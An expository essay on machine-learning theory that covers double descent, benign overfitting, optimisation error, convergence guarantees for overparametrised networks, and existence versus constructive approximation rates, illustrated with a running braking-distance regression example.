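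In a benign case, the target depends on 5 features of variance 1, the model also receives 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 1/10,000 each, and the noise again has variance 1. Given 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution fits every label exactly. It fits patterns that many examples share mainly with the 5 strong features, and whatever is peculiar to a single example with the weak ones. A new example has a different combination of weak features, so the memorised noise adds only about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to its squared error. Estimating the five strong weights adds about 0.05. The excess risk is therefore roughly 0.06, compared with about 0.05 for regression on the five useful features alone, even though the model has 100 times as many parameters as examples.

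Once a model can fit its training data exactly, the relative scale of its features therefore matters much more than their number. Lavie and colleagues show the same thing by fitting polynomials to several target functions. Below the threshold for an exact fit, the error depended heavily on the degree, while above it any sufficiently high degree worked well. They also varied how strongly the scaling of the polynomials favoured low degrees. This had no effect below the threshold, because rescaling a feature does not change a unique least-squares fit. Above it, the scaling determines which exact fit has the smallest norm. The modeller must still choose, mainly which fits the method should favour, but the results were less sensitive to this choice than they had been to the degree below the threshold.

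It is less clear how far this explains deep networks, which learn their own features. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) offer an account in which features can change during training. They divide the directions in which the training-set predictions could move into those along which training reduces the loss and a "reservoir" of those along which it does not. They prove that nothing in the reservoir affects any test prediction, so label noise there is harmless.

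But their equations for squared loss also imply that training does not change the errors in the reservoir. The network has not fitted the noise there, so this result alone cannot explain a network that has fitted every noisy label.

Litman and Guo's second argument covers noise that training does fit. Real patterns push the predictions the same way in batch after batch, so their effect grows in proportion to training time T. Noise pushes them in varying directions, so its effect grows only like T/√M plus a term of order √T. This argument does address interpolation, but it assumes that replacing a couple of training examples would barely change the relevant gradients, which is close to what the theory was meant to establish for large networks.

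### Whether parameters measure complexity

The trade-off may be sound, and the number of parameters may be the wrong measure of complexity to plot error against. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue this in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). They found that in the classical models said to show double descent, the second descent appears when the experimenter starts to vary complexity along a second axis. For example, in their experiment with random forests, which average many decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves per tree until the trees fitted the data, then increased the number of trees. Adding leaves makes each tree more flexible, whereas averaging more trees smooths the result, so there is little reason to expect a single U-shaped error curve across both stages.

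The change of axis is less obvious in linear regression because p keeps growing. But once p exceeds M, the fit always uses M directions, and adding more features only changes those directions.

One can instead count effective parameters. In linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the measure is M times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over inputs. With noise variance 1, this equals M times the variance column in the first regression table. On new inputs, it is 1,000 for the model with 90 features and 11 for the model with 1,000 features. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. Effective parameters kept increasing with model size on training inputs, but fell on test inputs once the networks had passed the threshold.

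*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses the curvature of the training loss for the same purpose. A direction in weight space with curvature λ counts as λ/(λ + α), where α is a fixed constant, so directions that the data determine well count as nearly 1 and the rest as nearly 0. The total, computed from training data alone, closely followed the double descent of the test loss.

Andrew Gordon Wilson goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He reproduces double descent in a linear model alongside an 18-layer network, and holds that established theory already covers both double descent and benign overfitting. The theory he has in mind bounds the error of the function that training returns, according to how well it fits and how briefly one could describe it. A huge class does no harm to such a bound if training settles on a compressible function.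 Random labels are no embarrassment either, since a network that has memorised them has no short description. (Bounds based on the size of the weights follow a similar strategy.)

With these replies, one can still hold that needless complexity causes error. They are less useful for choosing a model size, because both measures for neural networks require a trained network. An engineer who must choose N before training cannot know how many effective parameters the network will have. She would have to train networks of several sizes, and she could then measure their error directly on a held-out test set.

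Practitioners may seldom encounter the double-descent peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear when researchers measure how the error of language models or large image models changes with size, and suggests that early stopping and the usual training methods may be the reason. Textbooks have begun to change, as Neal urged in 2019. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a reference chapter for particle physicists, prints the U-shaped curve and the double-descent curve side by side.

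## The error left by training as a third term

The split into approximation and estimation error takes for granted that the engineer can find h, the function in her class that fits the sample best. For straight lines, a formula gives it. For a neural network, she has to run gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest, and stop at some point. If training returns a different function p, the excess risk has three parts:

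R(p) − R(f) = [R(g) − R(f)] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(p) − R(h)].

The last bracket is the optimisation error, which Brown and Ali found to be part of the variance. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), Bottou and Bousquet added this error to the classical split to work out how precisely a learner should optimise.

The optimisation error can be negative, because h has the lowest training loss but not the lowest risk. In the regression example with 90 features and 100 records, the best ridge penalty cut the excess risk from 10 to 0.59. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, so the engineer could get an optimisation error of about −9.

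### Learning limited by computing time

In Bottou and Bousquet's version of the problem, the modeller has a limited supply of examples and computing time. She chooses a model class, the number of examples to use and a tolerance ρ, which is how far above its minimum the training loss may remain. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the examples run out first and large-scale if the computing time does.

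The braking problem is small-scale. A computer fits 100 records in an instant, so the engineer can make the optimisation error negligible and is left with the classical trade-off between approximation and sampling error. In a large-scale problem, perfecting the fit to some examples leaves less time to train on others.

Bottou and Bousquet compared several optimisers, including gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. A step of gradient descent uses all M examples, so with N parameters it takes about MN operations. Each step multiplies the gap between the training loss and its minimum by roughly 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example per step, which takes only N operations, but its gradients are noisy. After t steps the gap is about νκ²/t, where ν measures the noise.

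For the last row of the table below, suppose the modeller wants the estimation and optimisation errors to add up to about ε. She can then set ρ to about ε. Bottou and Bousquet bound the estimation error by ((N/M)·log(M/N))^α, where α lies between 1/2 and 1 depending on the loss and the data, so she needs about N·ε^(−1/α)·log(1/ε) examples. Ignoring constants, the costs are:

| | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
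|---|---|---|
| Cost of one step | MN | N |
| Steps to reach tolerance ρ | κ log(1/ρ) | νκ²/ρ |
| Time to reach tolerance ρ | MNκ log(1/ρ) | Nνκ²/ρ |
| Time to reach error ε on new data | N²κ·ε^(−1/α)·log²(1/ε) | Nνκ²/ε |

Gradient descent is clearly the better optimiser when N = 1,000, κ = 10 and ν = 1,000 (in least squares, ν grows in proportion to N). To fit a million examples to within ρ = 0.000001, gradient descent needs about 140 steps and 10¹¹ operations, while stochastic gradient descent needs 10¹¹ steps and 10¹⁴ operations.

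If the target error on new data is 0.001 and α is 1/2, stochastic gradient descent, the cruder optimiser, reaches it in 10¹¹ operations. In the same time, gradient descent only reaches an error of about 0.034, because each of its steps must go through every example, which limits it to about 3 million examples.

Stochastic gradient descent has a smaller advantage when α = 1, which is achievable for squared loss. Gradient descent then needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations to reach 0.001, only five times as many as stochastic gradient descent. If κ is also 100 instead of 10, gradient descent is about twice as fast as stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is certain to be faster only as ε becomes very small.

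Bottou and Bousquet also kept the model class fixed and left out the approximation error, so their results help with choosing an optimiser but not a model size. They assumed a linear model and a convex loss, so training could not get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

### Functions that training does not reach

Neural networks offer no such guarantee, and training can miss good functions in the class. Suppose the engineer fits her braking data with a network of ten hidden layers, each with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This class contains a close approximation to x². In each layer, one unit can pass the speed to the next layer while the other keeps a running maximum of straight lines, so the network can output the maximum of 11 lines. If these are tangents to x² at evenly spaced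 points, the approximation error is below 0.000001.

Suppose she starts training in a common way, with all the constants at zero and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Each unit then has an even chance of outputting zero. Since all speeds are positive, a unit that outputs zero at one speed does so at every speed. A layer is dead if all its units output zero, which happens to a layer of n units with probability 2^(−n). One dead layer cuts the input off from the output. With ten layers of two units, the probability that at least one layer is dead is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

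Gradient descent cannot revive the network, because the gradient is zero for every parameter except the constant added at the output. (This takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, as software usually does.) Training can do no better than the best constant, 1/3, which has an excess risk of 0.0889, nearly all of it optimisation error. Wider layers make the problem easy to avoid. Its probability falls to 48% with four units per layer and to 1% with ten.

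Training can also be too slow to reach a good function. One example is a network with one hidden layer of very many ReLU units, whose kinks are spread evenly over the input range, when only the output weights are trained and the data has no noise. Each unit adds a bend at its kink, so the output weights determine the second derivative of the network's output. The gradient for each weight comes from integrating the current error twice, which divides the amplitude of a sine-wave error, sin(ωx), by ω². Computing the change in output from the change in weights takes two more integrations and divides by ω² again. Apart from effects at the ends of the range, the error therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to 1/ω⁴.

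A wave that oscillates ten times as fast thus takes 10,000 times as many steps to learn. If training also moves the kinks, a similar calculation for the early part of training gives a rate of about 1/ω² for fast waves, and the factor drops to 100. With 1,000 units, the class can approximate ten full cycles of a wave of height 1 to within 0.0005, so its limits do not explain the slow learning.

This tendency to learn slow variation first, called spectral bias, can also help, because independent label noise is spread evenly over all frequencies and a network that has learned only the low ones has fitted little of the noise. Spectral bias therefore raises the optimisation error when the target oscillates rapidly, and can make it negative when the target is smooth.

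### When many functions fit equally well

An engineer can often detect failures like these because the training loss stays well above the noise level. The third term is less useful when many functions fit the data perfectly. Bottou and Bousquet assume that h is unique, but in the regression example with 1,000 features and 100 examples, infinitely many sets of weights give zero training loss.

Gradient descent selects one of them according to where it starts. Every gradient is a combination of the 100 examples' feature vectors, so training never changes the weights in the other 900 directions. It ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. On average, the excess risk is 0.9 times the squared distance from the starting weights to the true ones, plus 0.11 for noise. With true weights of squared length 1, this gives:

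| Starting weights | Training loss | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| The true weights | 0 | 0.11 |
| All zero | 0 | 1.01 |
| Random, with squared length 4 | 0 | 4.61 |

The class, the data and the optimiser are the same in every row. If h is whatever exact fit training found, the optimisation error is zero in all three rows. If h is the minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero, the optimisation errors are −0.9, 0 and 3.6. The identity holds for either choice of h, but it no longer determines how much of the risk is due to training.

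Theorists often avoid this ambiguity by measuring optimisation error on the training sample, as the gap between the training loss and its lowest possible value. That gap is zero in all three rows, so the whole difference between the rows counts as estimation error. But the usual bound on estimation error is useless for networks that can fit random labels.

Finding a perfect fit to the training data may therefore not be enough for good generalisation. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, cite several proofs that gradient descent can minimise the training loss of very large networks, and a 2021 proof by Kohler and Krzyżak that the resulting networks do not generalise well. In the 2021 result, this means that the networks fall short of the minimax rate. Their predictions can still be useful, so the result is compatible with the good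 accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured.

### Bounding all three errors together

A proof that gives a guarantee for a trained network has to bound all three errors for the same class of networks and the same training procedure. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2020) does this for a very simple procedure that draws K random sets of weights and keeps the one with the lowest training loss, without taking any gradient steps.

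Jentzen and Welti (2020), in *Overall error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, replaced the random draws with K runs of stochastic gradient descent from random starting points. They considered targets with bounded slope and a network with L layers of weights, each at most w units wide. Leaving out factors that do not depend on M or K, they bounded the average distance from the target by the sum of

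- an approximation term, (the smaller of L and the narrowest hidden layer's width)^(−1/d),
- an estimation term, M^(−1/4)·log M, and
- an optimisation term, K^(−1/(2L(w+1)²)).

With three layers of weights and a width of 10, the exponent in the last term is −1/726. Halving that term would take 2⁷²⁶ (about 10²¹⁸) times as many restarts. The bound is so weak because the proof relies only on the chance that one of the starting points is already close to good weights. The bound would be the same if stochastic gradient descent took no steps. Jentzen and Welti call their rate "presumably far from optimal".

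### Comparing the trained network with a constructed one

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review a more successful approach. It compares the trained network p with a network q that approximation theorists have explicitly constructed from the target, instead of with the empirical risk minimiser. Write R̂ for the empirical risk. Adding and subtracting terms gives

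R(p) − R(f) = [R(p) − R̂(p)] + [R̂(p) − R̂(q)] + [R̂(q) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R(f)].

The first and third brackets are each at most the largest gap between empirical and true risk over the class. The last is the approximation error of q. The second is the optimisation error, redefined as how much worse p fits the sample than q does. With this definition, training no longer has to find a minimiser, and the number of minimisers does not matter. The engineer could not build q without knowing the target, but the proof requires only that q's weights be explicit.

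The proof must still show that training does almost as well as q. It uses a parallel network, whose output is a weighted sum of many small, separate subnetworks. The outer coefficients, which weight the subnetworks, start at zero, and the inner weights start at random values.

1. The constructed network q is itself a weighted sum of subnetworks. If the trained network has enough random subnetworks, several of them will start close to each subnetwork of q.
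2. Keep the inner weights at their starting values. Pick k random subnetworks close to each one in q, give each of them 1/k of its coefficient, and give all the others zero. The result is nearly the same function as q, and spreading the coefficients out divides the length of the coefficient vector by √k.
3. With the inner weights fixed, the output is linear in the outer coefficients, so squared loss is convex in them and gradient descent can find coefficients that do almost as well as those in step 2.
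4. In reality the inner weights change too. After each step the algorithm projects them back into a small ball around their starting values, which limits how much they can upset the comparison. The larger k is, the smaller the effect.

Step 1 is the most demanding. If a subnetwork has J weights drawn uniformly from −B to B, the chance that they all fall within δ of their target values can be as small as (δ/2B)^J. For 20 weights and δ equal to a tenth of the range, that is one in 10²⁰.

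The main regression theorem in the review, which Kohler, Cho and Krzyżak proved in 2025, bounds the expected excess risk for a target of smoothness s by a constant times

(log M)⁵·M^(−s/(2s+d)).

The exponent is half that of the minimax rate, so even without the logarithms, matching the minimax rate's guarantee for M examples takes M² examples. With one input, s = 2, M = 100,000 and constants set to 1, the power of M is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the minimax rate. The factor (log M)⁵ is about 200,000, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at this sample size.

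Its proof still contains the classical balance. The constructed network divides the input space into a grid with G cells in each direction. Its approximation error is of order G^(−2s), and the absolute values of its outer coefficients sum to about G^d. The estimation error is at most about G^d/√M, ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting this bound equal to the approximation error gives the exponent above. This balance determines G and the limit on the outer coefficients, but not the number of subnetworks, because the estimation bound depends on the total size of the coefficients, not their number (a form of norm control). The theorem sets a minimum number of subnetworks but no maximum, and the extra parameters are there to make training succeed.

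The theorem's other conditions are far from ordinary practice:

- Each subnetwork has a width of 18(q+d)^(d+1), where q is here the largest whole number below s, and a depth proportional to log M. For ten inputs and s = 2, the width is about 5 trillion units.
- The number of subnetworks must grow faster than M^(c(log M + 1)) for some constant c, which is faster than any power of M.
- The first-layer weights start anywhere between −M and M, and the inner weights together may move a distance of at most 1.
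- The number of training steps is the square of M times the number of subnetworks, and the modeller keeps the step with the lowest training loss.

### Near-optimal rates for very large networks

Michael Kohler removed several of these conditions in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025). He used a smooth activation function and ordinary gradient descent without projection, and proved a rate of M^(−2s/(2s+d)+ε) for any ε > 0, almost the minimax rate. The numbers of subnetworks and training steps grow only as fast as a fixed power of M.

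Kohler and colleagues extended the result in 2026 to data in which successive examples depend on one another, as in a time series, provided the dependence fades exponentially with time. They also showed that if the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension d*, d* replaces d in the rate. For example, an image might have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways.

In principle, these theorems come close to the best possible guarantee for a network that gradient descent can produce, but the networks they require are impossibly large. With one input and s = 1, the 2026 theorem requires more than M¹⁰⁶ subnetworks, which is more than 10²¹² for 100 braking records.

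Gradient descent also has a limited role in the proofs. As Kohler and colleagues point out, the relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values, and training mainly chooses the outer coefficients. In effect, it selects useful functions from a very large random collection. If practical networks succeed by learning features absent at the start, the proofs do not explain their success.

Much smaller parallel networks can work well, though. Jiao and colleagues used gradient descent without projection to train networks of 8 to 512 subnetworks, each with 34 parameters, to solve a one-dimensional differential equation from its values at 512 points. As the number of subnetworks grew, the median error fell from 4.3% to 0.11% and the inner weights moved less. The largest network had about 17,000 parameters, 34 times the number of points. The problem was easy, with no noise and a solution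 made of two cosine waves, but the experiment suggests that the astronomical sizes are a product of the method of proof rather than a requirement of training.

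## Approximation guarantees that do not say how to find the network

Theorists usually work out how fast the approximation error falls by proving that some network with N neurons comes close to the target. The proof is an existence guarantee if it shows only that such a network exists, and a constructive guarantee if it also gives a procedure for finding its weights. For one class of functions of ten variables, a constructive proof guarantees an error of 0.01 with about 10 billion neurons, while an existence proof guarantees the same error with about 2,200.

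The networks in this section have one hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron has d + 2 adjustable parameters if training can change its inner weights, but only one, its output coefficient, if those weights are fixed.

### Barron's random draw

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the existence guarantee that supplied the approximation term in his 1994 bound. In the braking example, each neuron can output 1 if the speed x is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. If the thresholds have density 2t between 0 and 1, the share of them below x is x², so the target x² is the average of the neurons' outputs.

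Suppose we draw N thresholds at random from this density and average the N neurons. The output at speed x has mean x² and variance x²(1 − x²)/N. The expected squared error, averaged over speeds, is 2/(15N), or 0.0013 for 100 neurons. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the average, so there is a network of 100 neurons with an error of at most 0.0013.

Barron's proof extends this to every target for which C, the average frequency weighted by the size of the Fourier transform, is finite:

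1. Write the target as a sum of waves. Rescale each wave so that its slope is at most C. The target, minus its value at zero, is then an average of rescaled waves.
2. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a staircase of steps can match it as closely as desired. On inputs of length at most 1, the heights of the steps add up to at most 2C.
3. A sigmoid neuron with large inner weights is nearly a step. The target is therefore a limit of averages of neurons whose heights are at most 2C.
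4. Draw N of these neurons at random and average them. The expected squared error is at most 4C²/N, and some draw does at least that well.

The root-mean-square error therefore falls like N^(−1/2) for any number of inputs.

The engineer cannot carry out step 4 because she does not know which distribution to draw from. In the braking example, the density 2t is the slope of the target, and in general she would need the target's Fourier transform. If she knew the distribution, finding a good draw would be easy, because squared error cannot be negative and so at least half of all draws have no more than twice the average error.

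Random placement is also inefficient when there are few inputs. Placing 100 thresholds at the square roots of 0.005, 0.015 and so on reduces the squared error in the braking example to about 0.000008, roughly 1/160 of the average for random placement.

The rate does not depend on d, but Petersen and Zech point out that the condition on C becomes more restrictive as d grows, so the guarantee covers a smaller class of targets. To meet the condition, it is enough that all derivatives of the target up to order d/2 + 2 (rounding d/2 down) are square-integrable. For ten inputs, that means derivatives up to order seven.

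The bound can also be very loose. Barron shows that C is at most √d for the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2). With ten inputs, the squared error is therefore at most 40/N, so guaranteeing an error of 0.002 takes 20,000 neurons. If the inputs are uniform in the unit ball, a constant function, which needs no neurons, has about the same error.

### A construction with neurons fixed in advance

Mhaskar and colleagues give a constructive theorem for ReLU networks. They first add a constant 1 to the d inputs and rescale the result to length 1, which turns every input into a point on a d-dimensional sphere. They also replace the ReLU by the absolute value |t|, which is equivalent up to a linear term because max(t, 0) = (t + |t|)/2. The construction then has three steps:

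1. Compute a polynomial P that approximates the target, using the target's values at the sample points.
2. Write P as an average of neurons. For every even polynomial P, there is another polynomial W of the same degree such that P(x) is the average of |x·y|·W(y) over all points y on the sphere.
3. Replace that average by a weighted sum over N fixed points, using a quadrature formula, a rule that integrates polynomials up to a certain degree exactly. Each fixed point gives the inner weights of one neuron, and W at that point, times the quadrature weight, gives its coefficient.

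The fixed points don't depend on the target or the training data, and the coefficients depend linearly on the target's values. For a polynomial of degree m, the construction uses about m^d neurons and has an error of about m^(−2), so the error falls as N^(−2/d), where N is the number of neurons.

With one input, W corresponds to the second derivative, which determines how much the slope must change at each kink. Joining points on a curve with straight lines has the same error rate, N^(−2). With d inputs, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 gives an error of about 0.01, again with constants set to 1, but it needs about 10^d points, which is 10 billion for ten inputs.

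### Two rates for the same functions

The constructive theorem applies to targets that are themselves averages of |x·y|·W(y) for a continuous function W. For the same targets, Mhaskar and colleagues also give an existence rate of N^(−(1/2+1/d)), multiplied by the square root of log N. Ignoring the logarithm and all constants, an error of 0.01 requires these numbers of neurons:

| Inputs, d | Constructive rate | Existence rate |
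|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 460 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2,200 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 4,300 |

Restoring the logarithm raises the existence figure for ten inputs from 2,200 to about 14,000, which is still tiny next to 10 billion.

The choice of proof also changes the result of the sizing rule. The square of the constructive rate is N^(−4/d), the same as in the earlier example with s = 2, so 100,000 examples with ten inputs again give N of about 3,700 and an error of 0.037. With the same estimation error, N/M, the existence rate gives N of about 190 and an error of 0.0019. If she chose 190 neurons but could only find a network as good as the constructive rate guarantees, her squared approximation error would be about 0.12, more than 60 times the 0.0019 she had planned for.

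For this reason, *Learning on manifolds without manifold learning* (Mhaskar and O'Dowd, 2024) objects to using approximation theory to choose the number of parameters and then leaving the weights to a separate optimisation. Mhaskar and colleagues go further, writing that existence results "lack practical utility unless they are constructive" and that a constructive proof makes it unnecessary to rely on empirical risk minimisation. They are right that the rates can mislead, but both claims are too strong.

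### How much of the gap is due to construction

The figure of 10 billion neurons comes from one construction. Liu, Mao and Xu (2025), in *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, proved a much better rate for fixed neurons. They spread the inner weights evenly over the sphere before seeing the target, then choose only the output coefficients, which is a least-squares problem. The root-mean-square error then falls like N^(−(1/2+3/(2d))). With ten inputs, an error of 0.01 takes about 1,200 neurons, fewer than the existence rate in the table gives.

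Their theorem covers averages of ReLU neurons with a square-integrable W. This includes the targets in the table, apart from the change of variables, because a continuous W on the sphere is square-integrable.

The two results are compatible because the table concerns the largest error on the sphere, which may be much larger than the root-mean-square error. Mhaskar and colleagues' theorem also covers the root-mean-square error, but only at the rate N^(−2/d), which Liu and colleagues improve for every d above 1. Under squared loss, the approximation error is an average over inputs, so Liu and colleagues' rate is the relevant one for the split, but it does not give engineers a guarantee at every input.

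The rate for fixed neurons is less surprising given how smooth the targets are. They have s = (d+3)/2 square-integrable derivatives, or 6.5 for ten inputs (fractional derivatives have a standard definition), and N^(−s/d) is the usual rate for that smoothness. Mao, Siegel and Xu (2024) showed in *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces* that, up to logarithmic factors, ReLU networks cannot beat this rate on such smoothness classes even if all their weights can be chosen freely.

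Piecewise-linear functions on a grid do not benefit from this extra smoothness. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) contrasts fixed ReLU neurons with finite elements, which are polynomial pieces on a mesh. When the degree of the pieces is fixed, a smoother target cannot improve the finite-element rate beyond a limit, which is N^(−2/d) for linear pieces. One difference is that the kink of a ReLU neuron runs across the whole input space, so N kinks can divide the space into far more than N pieces.

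The figure of 1,200 neurons is still based on setting all constants to 1, which makes it too low. Liu and colleagues bound the error by a constant times h^((d+3)/2), where h is the greatest distance from any point on the sphere of inner weights to the nearest neuron. For ten inputs, an error of 0.01 requires h to be about 0.49 radians if that constant is 1. A cap of this radius covers about 1/13,000 of the sphere, so the engineer would need at least 13,000 neurons. The constant in the theorem could raise the number further.

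Liu and colleagues show that drawing the inner weights uniformly at random, rather than placing them carefully, gives nearly the same rate, with N replaced by N/log N. They attribute this to random weights ending up almost evenly spread. Barron's random draw, by contrast, needs a distribution tailored to the target function.

### When the neurons have to move

Fixed neurons do badly on some targets that are in Barron's class but not in the smoother class. Barron proved that for any N functions fixed in advance, some target in his class has a squared error of at least order N^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs, compared with order 1/N for neurons fitted to the target. With ten inputs, halving the squared error could take 32 times as many fixed functions.

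The proof uses about m^d mutually orthogonal waves with frequencies up to m in every direction, each scaled to unit length. If m is chosen so that there are 2N waves, the squared lengths of their projections onto the span of N fixed functions add up to at most N, so at least one wave has half or more of its squared length outside the span. A wave with frequencies up to m can have a height of about C/m and remain in the class. Since m is about N^(1/d), the error in approximating that wave is of order C·N^(−1/d).

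In an extreme case, the target is a single ReLU neuron in an unknown direction, which one neuron with adjustable weights can represent exactly. But the ReLU's kink limits it to just under 1.5 square-integrable derivatives. For targets of that smoothness with ten inputs, Liu and colleagues' bound falls only like N^(−0.15), where N is the number of fixed neurons, so an error of 0.01 would take about 20 trillion of them.

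Fixed neurons may therefore be enough if the engineer's target is smooth in every direction. If the target instead depends on a few directions that she does not know, the existence rate describes a real advantage of neural networks, provided that training can find those directions.

### Searching for a network that exists

An existence guarantee is a valid bound on the approximation error, because that error does not depend on whether anyone can find the best network. The theorem can also help to detect optimisation error. Barron's bound holds for every distribution of inputs, including the training inputs, so without label noise some network has a training error of at most 4C²/N. An engineer who knows C and sees a much higher training loss can attribute the excess to the optimiser.

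Mhaskar and colleagues doubt that a network built only from values of the target can attain the existence rates. Barron answered this doubt for the basic N^(−1/2) rate in 1994. His estimation bound applies to networks fitted to noisy labels, and for any fixed number of neurons it shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The values therefore contain enough information to attain that rate, though more samples are needed, and using the information requires a search for the best-fitting network.

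Barron's 1993 paper includes a greedy algorithm, based on a lemma by Jones, that makes this search easier. It adds one neuron at a time and keeps the inner weights of the earlier neurons fixed. At each step, it replaces the current network with α times itself plus (1 − α) times a new neuron, choosing α and the neuron to reduce the squared error as much as possible.

To see why this works, imagine picking the new neuron at random from the distribution in Barron's proof. The average squared error would be at most α²e + (1 − α)²b², where b = 2C is the largest height of a neuron. The best neuron must do at least as well. With the best α, the new error is at most

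1/(1/e + 1/b²).

Each neuron thus adds at least 1/b² to the reciprocal of the error, so after N neurons the error is at most b²/N, the same bound as before. The algorithm does not require the distribution as input, and it need not solve each step perfectly, as long as the extra error at step n is of order 1/n².

Barron's rate therefore comes with a procedure for finding the network, provided the engineer can carry out each step. *Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on physical fields, notes that greedy algorithms also attain the sharper ReLU rates in many settings. The paper's own method instead fixes the inner weights, so that finding the coefficients is a convex problem.

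Each greedy step is still hard because the error can have many local minima. With ten inputs, a neuron has 11 inner weights, and trying ten values for each means testing 10¹¹ candidates. For 100 neurons, the greedy search would take 10¹³ tests, while trying all combinations at once would take 10¹¹⁰⁰. Barron had shown that the number of neurons need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but he wrote in 1993 that nobody knew of an algorithm that provably gives accurate estimates for his class in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

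### Whether a construction replaces risk minimisation

When the neurons are fixed, constructing the network can be the same as minimising the empirical risk. Under squared loss, the empirical risk minimiser is the least-squares fit, which the engineer can find by solving N linear equations. Liu and colleagues' guarantee concerns the best coefficients, and least squares is a natural way to estimate them from data. A constructive theorem can therefore make risk minimisation easy, but the engineer still has to do it.

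Mhaskar and colleagues still see a role for optimisation, but suggest that other objectives, such as finding good quadrature formulas, may be more valuable than minimising an expected loss. Their formula computes the coefficients directly from the target's values, and they have developed related methods for noisy data. But the theorem behind the figure of 10 billion neurons assumes exact values, so it does not show that the formula would beat least squares on noisy braking records.

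Trained networks may also do better than any known construction. A constructive rate is an upper bound, so a network with a thousand neurons might succeed even if one construction needs 10 billion. For these targets, the existence rate shows that much smaller networks can suffice with more than two inputs. Mhaskar and colleagues call N^(−2/d) unimprovable under certain smoothness assumptions, but that can hold only for a wider class of targets or for restricted methods, such as those whose weights must change continuously with the target.

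These rates do not establish whether gradient descent finds the smaller networks. Jiao and colleagues succeeded with small networks, but on an easy problem with one input. For a ten-input problem, neither 2,200 nor 10 billion is a reliable estimate of the size at which training will succeed. The two rates also do not apply directly to networks with several hidden layers.

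## Requiring weights that change continuously and have finite precision

Approximation rates relate error to the number of parameters. In principle, though, some networks of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy if one changes only the weights. This contradicts the usual view, which Mhaskar and colleagues repeat, that a good approximation needs many parameters. These networks store a huge amount of information in the digits of a few weights. Theorists have therefore proposed also requiring that the weights change continuously with the target function and fit into a limited number of bits.

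### Networks of fixed size

Maiorov and Pinkus found the first such network in 1999. It has two hidden layers and an S-shaped activation function made by joining an infinite list of functions that includes a close match for every continuous function of one variable. The weights only have to specify where in the list the match is.

Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, showed that familiar functions can do the same job, such as sine together with arcsine. Another of his constructions, which uses sine and rounding down, is easy to apply to the braking example:

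1. Divide the speeds into ten intervals and number them by rounding down.
2. Choose a weight w such that no sum of sin(w), sin(2w), …, sin(10w) with rational coefficients equals zero, unless all the coefficients are zero.
3. In interval n, predict the fractional part of s·sin(wn), where s is here a second weight. As s varies, the ten fractional parts together come as close as desired to any ten values between 0 and 1.

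The ten predictions thus depend on finding the right s. If the engineer wants each to be within 0.0005 of its intended value, a random s works with probability about 0.001¹⁰, so she should expect to try about 10³⁰ values of s. Yarotsky calls the search practically infeasible even when there are fairly few intended values to match.

In *Deep Network Approximation*, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) give explicit sizes for a network with a single, fairly simple activation function. It has 11 hidden layers of 36d(2d+1) units each, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, each layer has 7,560 units, and about 1.26 million adjustable weights suffice for any accuracy. They warn of a "curse of memory", because the precision needed to store the weights might grow exponentially with d.

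Networks with common activation functions such as ReLU or tanh cannot do this at a fixed size. Yarotsky proved that their output can change sign only a limited number of times, whereas a continuous target can oscillate any number of times. ReLU networks can still confine the information about the target to a few weights. In *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters*, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) built ReLU networks in which only three parameters depend on the target. The rest of the network grows with the desired accuracy but is the same for every target of a given smoothness.

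### Ten values in one weight

Decimal digits make the trick easier to see. At speeds of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the average braking distances are 0.000, 0.010, 0.040 and so on up to 0.810. Writing the ten three-digit values one after another gives a single thirty-digit weight:

θ = 0.000 010 040 090 160 250 360 490 640 810

To predict the distance at speed 0.7, the model multiplies θ by 10²¹, drops the whole-number part and reads the next three digits, 490.

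If the computer keeps only the first 15 digits, the model still gives the first five values, but it predicts a distance of zero at every speed from 0.5 upwards, where the true distances run from 0.25 to 0.81. Adding 10⁻²⁸ to θ raises the prediction at speed 0.9 from 0.810 to 0.910. With ten separate weights, rounding each to three digits would change no prediction by more than 0.0005.

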